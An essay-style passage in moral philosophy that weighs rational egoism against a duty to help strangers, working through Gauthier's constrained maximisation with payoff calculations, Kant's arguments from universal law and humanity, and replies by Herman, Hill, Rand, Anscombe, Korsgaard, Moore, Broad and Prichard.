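Suppose first that everyone can see what kind of person everyone else is. Cooperators then cooperate with each other and get 2/3, while straightforward maximisers find nobody to exploit and always get 1/3. A cooperator who meets a straightforward maximiser recognises him and protects herself, so she also gets 1/3. She therefore never does worse than he does, and she does better whenever she meets another cooperator. Stirner's egoist, who keeps the freedom to change his mind, would get 1/3.

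Mintoff (1993) explains in *Rational Intention, Rational Action* that there is a gap even in this easy case. If Anna and Ben will each cooperate only if they expect the other to, each may wait for the other and neither cooperate, even though both know all this. Defining a cooperator as someone who cooperates with other cooperators would be circular. The philosopher Richmond Campbell suggested that each could instead look for a readiness to return cooperation when the other person has gone first. People seem to look for roughly this trait in practice.

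Real people cannot see into each other so clearly. Gauthier called them "translucent", meaning that others can often tell what they are like but sometimes get it wrong. His argument then needs three probabilities:

- *r* is the proportion of the population who are constrained maximisers, and so the chance of meeting one.
- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
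- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one will fail to recognise him while he recognises her, so that he exploits her.

In every other meeting both people defect and get 1/3. A constrained maximiser therefore expects 1/3, plus 1/3 more whenever cooperation succeeds, minus 1/3 whenever somebody exploits her:

1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3

A straightforward maximiser expects 1/3, plus 2/3 more whenever he exploits somebody:

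1/3 + 2*rq*/3

The constrained maximiser does better if

*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*

The 2 appears because exploiting somebody gains twice as much as cooperating does. The other term reflects what cooperators lose to exploiters, and it grows as cooperators become rarer. If half the population are cooperators, *r* is 1/2 and the right-hand side is 3. The chance of recognising a fellow cooperator must then be more than three times the chance of being exploited. With other payoffs the number changes. If *c* is the value of mutual cooperation and *d* the value of mutual defection, with 1 and 0 for exploiting and being exploited as before, the condition becomes

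*p*/*q* > (1 − *d*)/(*c* − *d*) + (1 − *r*)*d*/[*r*(*c* − *d*)]

Suppose that in a population evenly divided between cooperators and exploiters, cooperators recognise each other two times in three and exploiters fool them one time in five. The ratio of these rates is 3⅓, so cooperators do slightly better, expecting about 0.41 to the exploiters' 0.40.

The number of existing cooperators also matters. With the same powers of recognition, the condition holds only if cooperators make up more than three-sevenths of the population. If only one person in ten is a cooperator, a cooperator needs to be eleven times as likely to recognise another cooperator as to be exploited by a non-cooperator. In Hobbes's state of nature, where nobody cooperates yet, the first person to try cooperating can only lose.

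Gauthier took the proportion as given, which critics have objected to. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improved the model by allowing cooperators to exploit each other by accident. With the payoffs used here, this helps Gauthier a little, since the pair then average 1/2, compared with 1/3 if both had defected. But Franssen argued that the reasoning suits only a single rational person who joins a population of simple rule-followers. If everybody is choosing what kind of person to be, nobody can treat the others' choices as fixed. Mintoff similarly argues that if Anna must take account of Ben's reasoning when she decides whether to disarm, as Gauthier insisted, she should also take account of it when she decides what kind of person to become.

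This objection shows that a society of cooperators and a society of exploiters can both be stable, and that an egoist's best choice depends on which one he lives in. It does not show that cooperation is irrational. Most people live among many cooperators, so the objection matters more for explaining how morality began than for deciding whether to be honest now.

### Whether it pays better to pretend

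The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on egoism objects to any argument that egoists should really come to care about others, because an egoist only needs to look like a cooperator. If he treats people well for long enough, they will trust him whatever his motives are, and many of them will not be interested in his motives anyway. Really caring about others also carries a risk, because it may one day lead him to make a sacrifice that is never repaid.

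In Gauthier's model, *q* rises as exploiters get better at pretending. If they go from fooling people one time in five to one time in four, the ratio in the example falls from 3⅓ to 2⅔, and exploitation becomes more advantageous. Gauthier replied that cooperators have every reason to get better at reading people, since the whole benefit of being a cooperator depends on it. But exploiters have just as much reason to get better at hiding. Psychologists would have to find out which side is ahead, and the answer will probably be different in a village than on a website.

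The choice between two types also leaves out the most tempting option, which is to be trustworthy with people who know you well and cheat those who don't. A restaurant owner might charge his regular customers fairly and overcharge tourists. He loses nothing his regulars could offer him, and tourists rarely find out. Gauthier could say that the owner's character will show, and that a man who cheats tourists will sooner or later cheat a regular. That may often happen, but plenty of people cheat strangers all their lives and stay honest with the people who know them.

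A person also cannot just decide to be a cooperator. Chiotis (2012), in *Morals by Convention*, objects that Gauthier never explained how people come to internalize the constraint. Upbringing is the obvious answer, since children learn to keep promises long before they can calculate the benefits. That explains why many people are honest, but it gives the Foole no reason to become honest.

Even if you benefit from *being* a cooperator, it may not make sense to *act* as one when you could get away with defecting. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh summarizes Gauthier's argument as moving from the claim that it is rational to acquire the disposition to the claim that it is rational to act on it. But a violent temper can be useful too, because people avoid crossing a man who has one. It doesn't follow that he is sensible to smash up a restaurant when a waiter does cross him. Gauthier defended his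 argument by saying that we should judge a way of reasoning by how well people do who reason that way, and that people who always choose whatever gains them the most end up with less. He later narrowed the claim, holding that carrying out a plan is rational only if you can still expect to do better by it than if you had never adopted it. This condition rules out smashing up the restaurant but still covers most ordinary promises, since Anna and Ben both do better by keeping their agreement than they would have done without one.

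### Sacrifices that nobody repays

Cooperation normally involves accepting a small loss now for larger gains later. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that this reasoning cannot justify giving up your life or your sight, because no later gain can make up for losing them.

Gauthier's approach has more to offer here than ordinary egoism, because an agreement can be worth making even if keeping it may kill you. Suppose two fishermen work the same boat, and each has a one in fifty chance of going overboard during the season. Whoever goes overboard will drown unless the other rescues him. A rescue always succeeds but kills the rescuer half the time. If neither would rescue the other, each has a one in fifty chance of dying. If they sincerely agree to rescue each other, the chance falls to about one in a hundred. Two egoists should want this agreement, and each should want to be someone the other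 can trust to keep it.

But when one of them falls in, the man on deck has an even chance of dying if he jumps and no risk if he doesn't. He would now be better off if he had never made the agreement, so by Gauthier's later rule he has no reason to keep it. His friend could have foreseen this, so the agreement was worthless from the start. By the rule in *Morals by Agreement* he perhaps ought to jump, but then an egoist must accept that it can be rational to die for an arrangement that can no longer benefit him. Few people who began by caring only about themselves would accept that. Gauthier's case for keeping burdensome promises is therefore good, but it is weak when keeping the promise would be fatal.

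### People with nothing to bargain with

If you owe things to other people because cooperation with them benefits you, then you owe nothing to anyone whose cooperation is worthless to you and who cannot hurt you. *Gauthier's Liberal Individual* (Ripstein, 2010) describes Gauthier's theory as emphasising rights against force and fraud, private property and the keeping of contracts. A person outside the agreement lacks even these. On this theory you would have no duty to help a severely disabled man with no family or friends and, worse, you would do him no wrong by robbing him, so Gauthier's morality protects people like him no more than Stirner's does.

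Gauthier added a rule against making yourself better off by making somebody else worse off, because people will not willingly cooperate on terms that reflect earlier robbery. A farmer who wants only the disabled man's well is not looking for his cooperation, so the rule gives the farmer no reason to leave him alone.

Gauthier's theory includes some people it may seem to exclude. Eggers, in *Applied ethics*, points out that the agreement is hypothetical, so a small child or a patient in a coma is not excluded just for being unable to agree. Inclusion depends on what someone has to offer. Gauthier noted that old people have already earned their care by working, and children will work later. Parents will also refuse to deal with anyone who harms their child, which protects children who will never be able to work.

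Gauthier accepted the remaining exclusions, writing that animals and people with severe disabilities from birth fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. He did not think this permitted cruelty, since most people feel sympathy, and he expected those who cooperate to come to care about each other. But his theory was meant to find reasons that would hold for people who feel no sympathy. Silvers and Francis (2005), in *Justice through Trust*, describe the wider complaint that social contract theories put such "outliers" beyond the reach of equal justice.

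One can reply that an unpleasant conclusion does not count against a theory if its premises are true. If people's only reasons come from what they already care about, an egoist may have no reason to spare the disabled man. That is a fair reply to someone who only dislikes the conclusion. But Gauthier took those premises from economics and did little to defend them against someone who thinks the man's suffering is itself a reason to leave him alone. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who took rational egoism very seriously, did not think it was the only reasonable view.

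Whether Gauthier's theory gives you a duty to rescue a drowning stranger depends on who he is. If he belongs to your own society, you might just as easily have been the one in the water. You would both gain from a general practice of rescue, even if it meant getting your clothes wet and probably even if it cost a month's wages, since a life is worth much more than that to the person who would lose it. As a constrained maximiser, you would then have a reason to go in, even though he will never repay you and nobody is watching. If he comes from a country whose people you will never meet, or could never have rescued anyone himself, you have made no such bargain with him and could gain nothing from one. The theory then gives you no duty to help him, although he needs help just as badly.

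## Kant's case that self-governing people owe one another help

Gauthier's theory gives you no duty to help a stranger who could never have helped you. Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), who taught philosophy in the Prussian city of Königsberg, thought you owe help even to that stranger. He argued that only people who govern themselves can have duties at all, and that everyone who does has a duty to help others. On this view, having duties doesn't make you less independent, though people who value their independence often suppose it does.

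### Why a duty has to be your own law

Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), distinguished two kinds of command. A hypothetical imperative applies to you only if you have a particular goal. For example, "Don't lie if you want to keep your good name" doesn't apply to a man who doesn't care about his good name. A categorical imperative applies whatever you want. Every "must" in Rand's ethics is hypothetical because it depends on the choice to live, so Kant would have concluded that her ethics contains no duties, and she would have agreed.

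Kant then asked how a categorical imperative could bind anybody. If the law comes from a king, a god or public opinion, you need a further motive for obeying it, such as fear of punishment. The law is then only advice on how to avoid punishment, and you can ignore it if punishment doesn't worry you. Kant called this dependence on an outside source heteronomy, and he thought every earlier moral philosopher had ended up with it. A law can bind you without any further motive only if it comes from your own will. Autonomy is the will's power to give itself such a law.

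For Kant, someone who always follows their strongest desire is not acting freely, because a desire they did not choose determines what they do. He thought that a free will has to act on laws, but not on laws imposed by anything else, and so "a free will and a will under moral laws are the same". If no particular desire can supply the content of these laws, the only thing left to define them is that they are laws, and laws hold for everyone. This led Kant to his test for maxims, the principles on which people act. You should act only on a maxim that you could also will to become a universal law.

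Kant admitted that this showed only what duty must be like if it exists. In the last part of the *Groundwork* he tried to show that it does. He argued that when you reason about what to do, you have to regard your conclusions as your own, because if you thought something else determined them, you would not credit them to your reason. So you must think of yourself as free, and therefore as subject to the laws of a free will. The claim about reasoning is plausible, but an egoist who deliberates also regards his conclusions as his own. "Everyone should look after himself" is a universal law too, and he may be happy to lay it down, so Kant needed to show that nobody could really will it.

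### The policy of never helping

Kant imagined a man who is doing well and sees other people struggling with hardships that he could relieve. "What has it to do with me?" the man asks. He won't take anything from them or even envy them, but he won't contribute to their welfare either. Kant tested this maxim by supposing that it became a law of nature, so that everybody always refused to help.

A world where nobody helps others is possible. Kant even thought that people might get on better in it than in a world where everyone talks about sympathy, sometimes practises it and cheats whenever they can. The maxim of not helping others differs in this way from the maxim of borrowing money on a false promise. If everyone short of money made false promises, nobody would believe them, and there would be no point in making one.

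But Kant thought that the man could not *will* a world without help. He has aims of his own, and since he is human, he may one day need other people to achieve them. Kant had argued earlier in the book that a rational person who wills an end also wills the necessary means in his power. So the man wants help to be available when he needs it, but he also wants a law under which nobody ever gives any. His will conflicts with itself, and he can end the conflict only by giving up his maxim.

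Kant objects that the man wants everyone else to follow a rule from which he exempts himself. This objection doesn't depend on others refusing to help him in return, since he may be so secretive that his refusals never harm him. It therefore covers the drowning stranger, who can't repay you and whom nobody will see you abandon.

Kant seldom used the universal law test to establish a positive duty. Kant's translator Allen Wood notes that of the ethical duties listed in the later *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), the duty to help is the only one Kant linked to universal law. Otherwise the test only rules out particular maxims. It can require help because Kant thought he could assume that every human being wants to be happy, and therefore wants assistance.

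### People who would rather do without

Kant recognised that some people apparently don't want help. In a footnote criticising the Golden Rule, he remarked that many people would gladly agree that others need not help them if this excused them from helping others. This objection seems to damage his own argument for a duty to help as much as it damages the Golden Rule.

Two kinds of people might accept a world without help. One is a gambler, a rich and healthy man who calculates that he would probably give more help than he received. The other is a hermit, who hates owing anything to anyone and has trained himself to give up any aim he cannot achieve alone.

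The American philosopher Barbara Herman answered both in "Mutual Aid and Respect for Persons" (1984). According to *Herman and Mutual Aid (I)* (2012), a post on a blog about Kant, she did not think it was a crude misunderstanding to read Kant's argument as an appeal to prudence. The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer read it this way in the nineteenth century and concluded that Kant's morality rested on egoism. On that reading, the gambler is right, because whether insurance is worth buying depends on the odds and on how much you dislike risk.

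Herman argued that Kant's case did not depend on how likely a person is to need help. The hermit can give up wanting a career, a family or a larger hut, but he cannot give up every end, since living alone is itself an end. Whatever his ends are, he has to be alive and able to think and act to pursue them. Herman thought that a rational person could not give up these conditions for having any ends at all for a less essential end, such as saving himself trouble. Nobody can be sure of securing these conditions alone, and if the hermit falls through the ice, somebody else will have to pull him out.

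This seems to answer the hermit, unless he would rather drown than accept help. Whether it answers the gambler is less clear. Motorcyclists accept a small risk of death for pleasure without contradicting themselves. Herman could point out that they still want an ambulance if they crash. But the gambler is willing to do without the ambulance too, because he expects to save more by abolishing ambulances than he loses. To show that he is irrational and not just reckless, a Kantian has to say that he may not weigh his existence as a rational being against his convenience. That claim comes from Kant's separate idea that rational beings have a worth that other things lack, not from the universal law test.

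If Herman is right, the duty to help is strongest when someone's ability to live and act is at stake. Helping a neighbour move a piano is a kindness you may refuse because you are tired, but you may not leave the stranger in the river to keep your trousers dry. Herman also thought the same reasoning limits the duty, since nobody could rationally accept a rule that required people to give up their own ability to live and act. You would therefore not have to attempt the even-chance rescue.

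### Humanity as an end

Kant thought that most things have worth only because somebody wants them, as a coat is worth something because people get cold. Rational beings are different because they set ends. He argued that each of us necessarily regards his own existence as an end in itself, and that everybody else does so on the same rational ground, so each person is an end for everyone. Kant concluded that we must always treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means.

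A false promise violates this rule because the lender could not agree to the purpose for which the borrower is using him. Leaving people alone satisfies the rule only in part. Kant wrote that humanity could survive if nobody contributed to anyone else's happiness or deliberately reduced it, but that this would be only a "negative" agreement with humanity as an end. If someone else really is an end for me, his ends must, as far as possible, be my ends too.

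Rand also called every human being an end in himself, and Huemer asked whether that meant an end for himself or for everyone. Kant clearly meant for everyone, so he could explain both why you must not push the stranger in and why you should pull him out. But he had to defend the step from "each person regards himself as an end" to "each person is an end for everyone". An egoist will say that each of us values himself on the same ground, "because I am me", but that this ground leads each of us to a different conclusion. Kant can reply that being me is not a quality that could make anyone valuable, while the ability to reason is, and other people have that as well. This is a good reply to an egoist who thinks he is valuable, but not to one who merely wants things for himself and makes no claim about his worth.

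A libertarian may accept that other people have this worth and still object that we respect choosers by leaving them alone. You can respect a chess player without helping her to win. The objection is quite strong where people want help with their projects, since Kant valued people for their reason, and their projects often come from desires that have little to do with reason. It is weak in the case of the stranger drowning in the river, who can make no more choices if she dies. It would be strange to respect her as a chooser without caring whether she survives.

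### What the duty asks

In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant held that everyone has a duty to adopt their own perfection and other people's happiness as ends. Baron and Fahmy, in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals*, explain why he did not choose one's own happiness and other people's perfection instead. Kant did not think one's own happiness could be a duty, because everybody already wants to be happy. And one person cannot perfect another, because someone's perfection as a person consists in setting their own ends according to their own idea of duty.

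Kant also limited what counts as help. Except with young children and the insane, I can benefit people only according to their own ideas of happiness. I may refuse them what I think will do them no good, unless they have a right to it, and I must not help with immoral ends. But I may not force a gift on someone and call it kindness. Kant noticed how easily a benefactor can humiliate people. A rich man should hardly think of his gifts as meritorious, since he sacrifices nothing to give them, and he should give in secret if possible. Kant even doubted whether such gifts count as beneficence, because the rich mostly owe their wealth to unjust government.

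The duty to help others is imperfect, so people are free to judge for themselves how to carry it out. Kant called this freedom a "playroom". Other people also have no right to force them to help.

Baron and Fahmy quote a passage in which Kant also set a limit. He held that I ought to sacrifice part of my welfare to others without hope of return, but that how far I should go depends largely on my "true needs", which each person must decide for himself. He added that a rule of giving up what you truly need to make other people happy "would conflict with itself" if everybody had to follow it. Kant did not explain the conflict, but an example suggests what he meant. If Anna sells her only winter coat to buy Ben an opera ticket, and Ben sells his to buy one for her, they both enjoy the opera but have no coat for the winter. Nobody who wants people to be happy could want everyone to follow that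 rule.

Kant thus disagreed with Rand by requiring concern for others, and with Comte by denying that others come first. He was not an impartialist either, since he said that I may vary my help greatly according to whom I love. In his sentence about true needs, he compared my needs with other people's *happiness* and did not mention their needs, so the sentence does not settle the even-chance rescue, where both my life and the stranger's are at stake. Kant also left each person to decide what he truly needs, so he probably did not mean the fixed conditions of rational agency on which Herman relied. Her argument does not need the phrase "true needs", but Kant's own limit on the duty to help is looser than hers.

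### A little help or a great deal

Thomas Hill, an American Kant scholar, argues in *Meeting Needs and Doing Favors* that the duty to help others in the *Metaphysics of Morals* is a rather minimal and indeterminate requirement, which people have to supplement with judgement guided by Kant's basic principles. On his reading, you must sincerely make other people's happiness one of your ends, but you may often pass up a chance to help because you would prefer to do something else. Some generous acts therefore go beyond duty, although Kant had no separate category for them. *Good but not required?* disputes that Kant's ethics leaves room for such acts, on the ground that he tended to dismiss talk of noble deeds as high-flown nonsense.

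David Cummiskey drew a much more demanding conclusion in *Kantian Consequentialism* (1996). He argued that if rational beings have a worth above everything else, we should protect as many of them as we can and help them achieve their ends. He thought Kant's distinction between strict duties not to harm and loose duties to help reflected Kant's moral intuitions and did not follow from his principles. Those principles, in Cummiskey's view, could even require us to sacrifice one person to save several. He would presumably consider the even-chance rescue a duty whenever the impartialist's calculation favoured it.

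Kant's own text is evidence against Cummiskey, because Kant wrote that humanity is an end we must never act against, not one for us to bring about. Cummiskey could answer that he was following Kant's argument and not Kant's opinions. But the argument depends on what kind of end a person is, and you can value people without thinking there should be as many of them as possible, or that two are worth twice as much as one. Kant said that a person has dignity and not a price, meaning that nothing can replace him as an equivalent. This makes it hard to justify killing one person to save two, but it does not show that the numbers are irrelevant when you can save either one or two.

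Hill's reading has the opposite problem. If I may choose when to help, I could apparently walk past a drowning stranger because I gave generously to a hospital last week. *Kant on Imperfect Duties*, a defence of the view that the duty leaves wide latitude, takes Kant's example to establish a duty not to adopt the maxim of never helping. Someone who helps occasionally has not adopted that maxim. Hill replies that we have to use judgement in such cases, and that a person who lets someone die to avoid getting wet can hardly claim to regard him as an end. That seems correct, but it means that we have less latitude when the other person's need is greater and helping requires less sacrifice.

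A reading between Hill's and Cummiskey's rests on Kant's warning that a wide duty does not permit exceptions, but only lets you limit one maxim of duty by another, as when love of your parents limits love of your neighbour. Baron and Fahmy call this the rigorist interpretation. You may decline to help only to do something else that falls under a duty, such as looking after your parents or developing a talent, though it may do less good than helping would. They think this is a natural reading of the passage, though not the only plausible one, and suggest softening it. Kant recognised an indirect duty to look after your own happiness, because misery tempts people to do wrong, so you might also decline when helping would make you seriously unhappy. If the month's wages pay your rent, all these readings except perhaps Cummiskey's could excuse you for going to work. But an excuse for refusing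 a charity collector may not justify leaving the man in front of you to drown, so the rigorist needs Herman's distinction as much as Hill does.

### Rand's attack on duty

Rand considered Kant the worst of all moral philosophers. Her main argument against him is in "Causality Versus Duty" (1970), which the Ayn Rand Institute has put online. She defined duty as the moral necessity of acting "for no reason other than obedience to some higher authority", whatever one's own goals. She thought duty would destroy reason, because it makes a person's own judgement irrelevant, and love, because nobody wants to be loved out of duty. She liked the reply of an old woman to a man who told her she had to do something: "there's nothing I've got to do except die." Rand wanted to replace duty with causality, which meant deciding what you want, finding out what it takes and accepting what you must give up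 for it.

Her definition describes heteronomy, which Kant rejected as firmly as she did. He refused to base morality even on God's commands. Unless we already had a moral idea of God, he argued, we would be obeying a being we imagined as powerful and vengeful, and the result would be the opposite of morality. Kant's dutiful person acts on a principle he has tested with his own reason.

Rand also complained that Kant gives moral credit only to people who act against their desires. She quoted his example of a man so unhappy that he longs for death, who stays alive only because it is his duty, and she inferred that, for Kant, an honest man deserves no credit unless he wants to steal. Kant's example is unattractive, but he chose it because it shows clearly that duty is the man's motive. It doesn't follow that wanting to do right makes an act worse. Baron and Fahmy point out that Kant later made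 it a duty to cultivate sympathy, and not to avoid sickrooms or debtors' prisons merely to spare oneself painful feelings.

The serious disagreement is about whether any "must" is unconditional. Rand thought an unconditional "must" would be "causeless", an order without a reason. But she also wrote that a personal promise "is the only valid, binding obligation", and she admired the man who scrupulously keeps his. Suppose he has promised to repay a loan and repaying it no longer suits him. If he must repay only when doing so serves his goals, the promise hardly binds him, but if he must repay anyway, at least one "must" is unconditional. Rand would probably have said that keeping promises always serves a rational person's goals, but the Foole in *Leviathan* denied this.

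An egoist could still ask what reason anyone has to obey Kant's law. Kant would not answer by pointing to some benefit, because the law would then be hypothetical, binding only on people who wanted that benefit. He answered that people already rely on reason whenever they decide anything, including whether to be selfish, and that this gives them a reason to be consistent. Whether consistency requires helping others depends on the arguments about universal law and humanity, which are open to the doubts already raised.

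### Making a law for yourself

The English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought Kant's basic idea of "legislating for oneself" was absurd. In "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958), she argued that legislation requires a legislator with superior power, and nobody has superior power over himself. She compared the idea to calling each of a person's decisions a vote, which he always wins one to nil.

Kant did not think that anyone could choose the content of the moral law. If he had meant that people make things right by deciding on them, her objection would be fatal. Wood explains in another note to Kant's text that Kant distinguished the legislator of a law, who announces it and attaches penalties, from its author, whose will creates the obligation. Kant was willing to call God the legislator of morality, but he thought that only the person under the obligation could be its author. In roughly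 the same way, an accountant should accept the total of a column of figures on her own authority rather than her boss's, but she cannot change what the figures add up to.

"Legislation" may then be a misleading word, and Anscombe deserves some credit for noticing this. If reason settles the law, a person's part in making it is to recognise it and hold himself to it. That is enough for sovereignty in the sense of judging for oneself what is right. It will disappoint someone who thinks he has only the duties he has accepted, because Kant would bind him to what he *would* accept if he reasoned well, even if he has never accepted it.

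A related puzzle is that someone who binds himself can apparently release himself whenever he likes. If you owe me five dollars, I can cancel the debt. If I owe myself five dollars, I can cancel that debt too, so it is hard to see how I was ever bound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* traces this thought to Hobbes, who wrote that "he that is bound to himself only is not bound." His example was a sovereign, who can repeal any law that troubles him and so was never bound by it. Stirner used much the same reasoning to free himself from his past promises.

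In 1959 the American philosopher Marcus Singer turned the puzzle into an argument against duties to oneself:

1. If Anna has a duty to Ben, Ben has a right against Anna.
2. Anyone who has a right can give it up, and so release the other person.
3. Nobody can release himself from a duty.

If Anna had a duty to herself, she could release herself from it, which is impossible according to the third premise, so she cannot have such a duty. This argument does not directly threaten the duty to help a stranger, which is owed to someone else. But it does threaten Kant's theory, because he thought that all duties bind us through our own reason. If we could cancel whatever our reason imposes, we could cancel the duty to help as well.

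Kant recognized this difficulty. In *Doctrine of the elements of ethics*, a part of the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he wrote that a duty to oneself looks like a contradiction at first glance, if the self that binds and the self that is bound are the same in every sense. He thought they were not, since we can think of a human being both as a free rational being and as a creature with desires. He also argued that without duties to oneself there would be "no duties whatsoever", according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself*. This second argument gives a reason to reject the puzzle's conclusion, but it does not show where the puzzle goes wrong.

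Later Kantians answer more clearly that the power of release belongs to debts and contracts, which exist because people agreed to them. A duty to value something for what it is works differently. You cannot release people from the duty to respect you, because you cannot stop mattering at will. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports the objection that a duty nobody can claim, waive or enforce is hardly a duty at all. That may be true of duties in the legal sense, but people often think they owe more than anyone could claim from them.

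Kanygina (2018) also replies, in *What We Owe to Ourselves*, that my power to release you from a debt without explanation does not show that I can release myself as freely. To opt out of a duty to myself, I would need a reason that respects the value of my own autonomy. This improves on the comparison with Hobbes's sovereign, who can repeal a law at will because he made it at will. A Kantian may drop a duty only if his reasoning was wrong, just as the accountant may change her total only if she finds a mistake.

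### Whether reasons are public

Even someone who accepts that reason binds him may think that it binds him only to himself. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard challenged this view in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She began, like Kant, with people who reflect on their desires and need reasons for acting on them. She argued that our reasons come from the ways we value ourselves, for example as a mother, a teacher or a citizen, and that none of these roles could matter to us unless we valued ourselves simply as human beings. This argument goes as far as the value of one's own humanity. Many philosophers have then looked for a further argument that leads from a person's own reasons to other people's.

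Korsgaard denied that a further argument is needed to get from one person's reasons to another's. Ludwig Wittgenstein had argued that a language cannot be essentially private, because a word that only one person could ever understand would have no standard of correct use. Korsgaard thought that reasons, too, are by nature shareable. If you are tormenting a stranger and he tells you to stop, you can't hear his words as mere noise. If he asks how you would like it, you realise that you would not only dislike it but resent it, because you would think that your tormentor had a reason to stop. That reason would be your humanity, so his humanity gives you a reason too.

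An egoist can accept that reasons are public in the sense that everyone can understand them. When you play chess, you can see why your opponent wants to take your queen, but that gives you no reason to let her. Philosophers call a reason like your opponent's agent-relative, meaning that it holds for a particular person, and distinguish it from agent-neutral reasons, which hold for everyone. Wittgenstein's argument does not seem to rule out agent-relative reasons, because the language we use to describe them is as public as any other.

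Korsgaard's best reply is to look at what people do when they reason together. A student who wants to see her teacher suggests a time, the teacher has to be somewhere else, and they keep trying until they find an hour that suits both. Each treats the other's commitments as reasons that count in their joint decision, rather than as obstacles. The chess players can ignore each other's reasons during the game only because they share a reason to play it. The egoist may answer that the student and teacher are merely bargaining, and that he could arrive at the same appointment by considering only his own schedule. He could in this case, but he would have no reason to make the appointment if the student had nothing to offer him.

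A consistent egoist also has to give up resentment. If a stranger left him to drown, he could be sorry about it, but he could not think the stranger had ignored a reason to help, unless helping would have benefited the stranger. Few egoists manage this. Rand didn't, since she called people who would do nothing to help an accident victim psychopaths. But an egoist who did manage it would not be contradicting himself. Korsgaard's argument works against people who think others ought to care about them, which is nearly everyone, but not against the rare egoist who doesn't think so.

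## Is another person's need a reason to act?

Korsgaard's argument does not work against the rare egoist who thinks that nobody else has a reason to care about him. Suppose he is on the bank and the stranger in the river is a child. He may still go in if the rescue would benefit him. But unlike nearly everyone else, he thinks the child's drowning gives him no reason to act apart from what he stands to gain or lose. Several philosophers have tried to prove him wrong, and this has been surprisingly hard.

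In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick (1838–1900), who taught moral philosophy at Cambridge, compared egoism with utilitarianism, the view that each person should promote everyone's happiness impartially. He was a utilitarian, but he could not show that it is irrational to put your own happiness first, and he thought nobody else had. According to Rounded Globe's *A More Reasonable Ghost*, he eventually found rational egoism just as defensible. He saw that the conflict would disappear if a God rewarded people for promoting the general happiness, since doing their duty would then always be in their own interest, but he left open whether this was a reason to believe in such a God.

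A generation later, British philosophers had largely stopped discussing egoism. Shaver (2022), in *The Decline of Egoism*, thinks the main cause was an argument about what makes actions right, though he allows that the Great War and declining belief in an afterlife may have helped. But the first well-known attack after Sidgwick was an attempt to show that egoism makes no sense.

### Whether egoism contradicts itself

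In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that although a pleasure can belong to me, its goodness cannot. If it is good that I have the pleasure, then it is good absolutely, and everyone has as much reason as I do to see that I get it. An egoist says that his own happiness is the only thing he should aim at, which Moore thought could be true only if that happiness were the only good thing in the world. But the egoist says the same about every other person's happiness when that person is choosing, so he has to hold that many different things are each the only good thing. Moore considered this contradiction a complete refutation of egoism.

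Moore's refutation of egoism fails, as C. D. Broad showed in *Certain Features in Moore's Ethical Doctrines* (1942). If Anna is an egoist, she can agree that Ben's pleasures are exactly as good as hers and still hold that she should produce good experiences in her own life and he should produce them in his. On this view, there is no single outcome that everyone should aim at, but that is not a contradiction. It does conflict with a principle that Sidgwick thought self-evident, that a rational being should aim at good generally and not merely at one part of it. Moore assumed this principle, which egoists reject.

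Broad noticed that Moore's reasoning would also refute strict altruism. A strict altruist tells Anna to aim at the good of everyone except Anna, and Ben to aim at the good of everyone except Ben, so they too have different ends. Moore's principle can also conflict with family duties. The Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard thought you may have a duty to help your father even when you could do more good by helping somebody else. Anyone who agrees cannot object to egoism merely because it tells people to pursue less than the greatest good.

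An egoist can also separate "good for me" from "good". John Mackie and Michael Smith have defended this distinction and the idea that what is good for me gives only me a reason. Moore thought the words "for me" only added confusion, because if the egoist's happiness is good, everyone has a reason to promote it, and if it is not good, he has no reason to pursue it himself. But people use the phrase without getting confused. We can understand that a wet summer is good for someone who sells umbrellas and bad for someone who sells ice cream without deciding whether wet summers are good absolutely. The distinction lets the egoist avoid contradiction, but it does not show that he is right. He can say that being rescued is good for the child, but he still has to explain why this gives him no reason to rescue her.

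A related charge is that egoism is inconsistent because people cannot all follow its advice. Gauthier thought that nobody had proved this. Shaver's answer, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on egoism, is simpler than Gauthier's. He says that egoism advises each person separately and does not rank the results from a neutral standpoint. If Anna and Ben both want the last seat at a hockey game, Anna can believe that Ben ought to take it while hoping that he won't.

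An egoist will probably keep her egoism to herself. She has little reason to recommend it to people whose selfishness could harm her, or to blame them for neglecting their own interests. Telling them that her conduct was good for her will not help justify it to them. Perhaps a theory that its believers cannot usefully state in public does not count as a moral theory. That would be a problem for ethical egoism, but rational egoism could be true even if it were always unwise to say so.

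### What makes the rescue right

Prichard's best-known essay, *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912), begins with someone who has been doing his duty but starts to wonder whether he would be justified in simply trying to have a good time. He asks for a proof that he should carry on. Philosophers since Plato had tried to supply one by showing that doing your duty is good for you. Prichard thought that this proof could succeed and still prove the wrong thing. Suppose that keeping promises always makes you happier. Learning this might make you more willing to keep them, but it wouldn't show that you were right to think you ought to keep them because you had made them.

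In "Duty and Interest", a lecture reprinted in his *Moral Writings* (2002), Prichard added that anyone who bases duty on advantage has to say that our *only* duty is to do what is to our advantage. He thought this was fatal to the view because nobody actually believes it. His Oxford colleague W. D. Ross agreed, and thought it "stares us in the face" that much of our duty consists in respecting other people's rights and furthering their interests, however much we lose by doing so. If you asked a rescuer why she dived in, she would say that the child was drowning, not that the swim benefited her, even if it did.

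Prichard weakened this argument by overstating it. He held that your own advantage is never what makes something a duty. If you don't want to get out of bed, he argued, thinking of what you would gain may make you less unwilling, but it won't make you think you have a duty to get up. This is plausible if "duty" means moral duty. But if someone saves a child to get a reward, the reward is a reason to save her. Prichard recognised only a moral "ought", so he had no good answer to a rational egoist, who makes claims about reasons in general and need not make any about duty.

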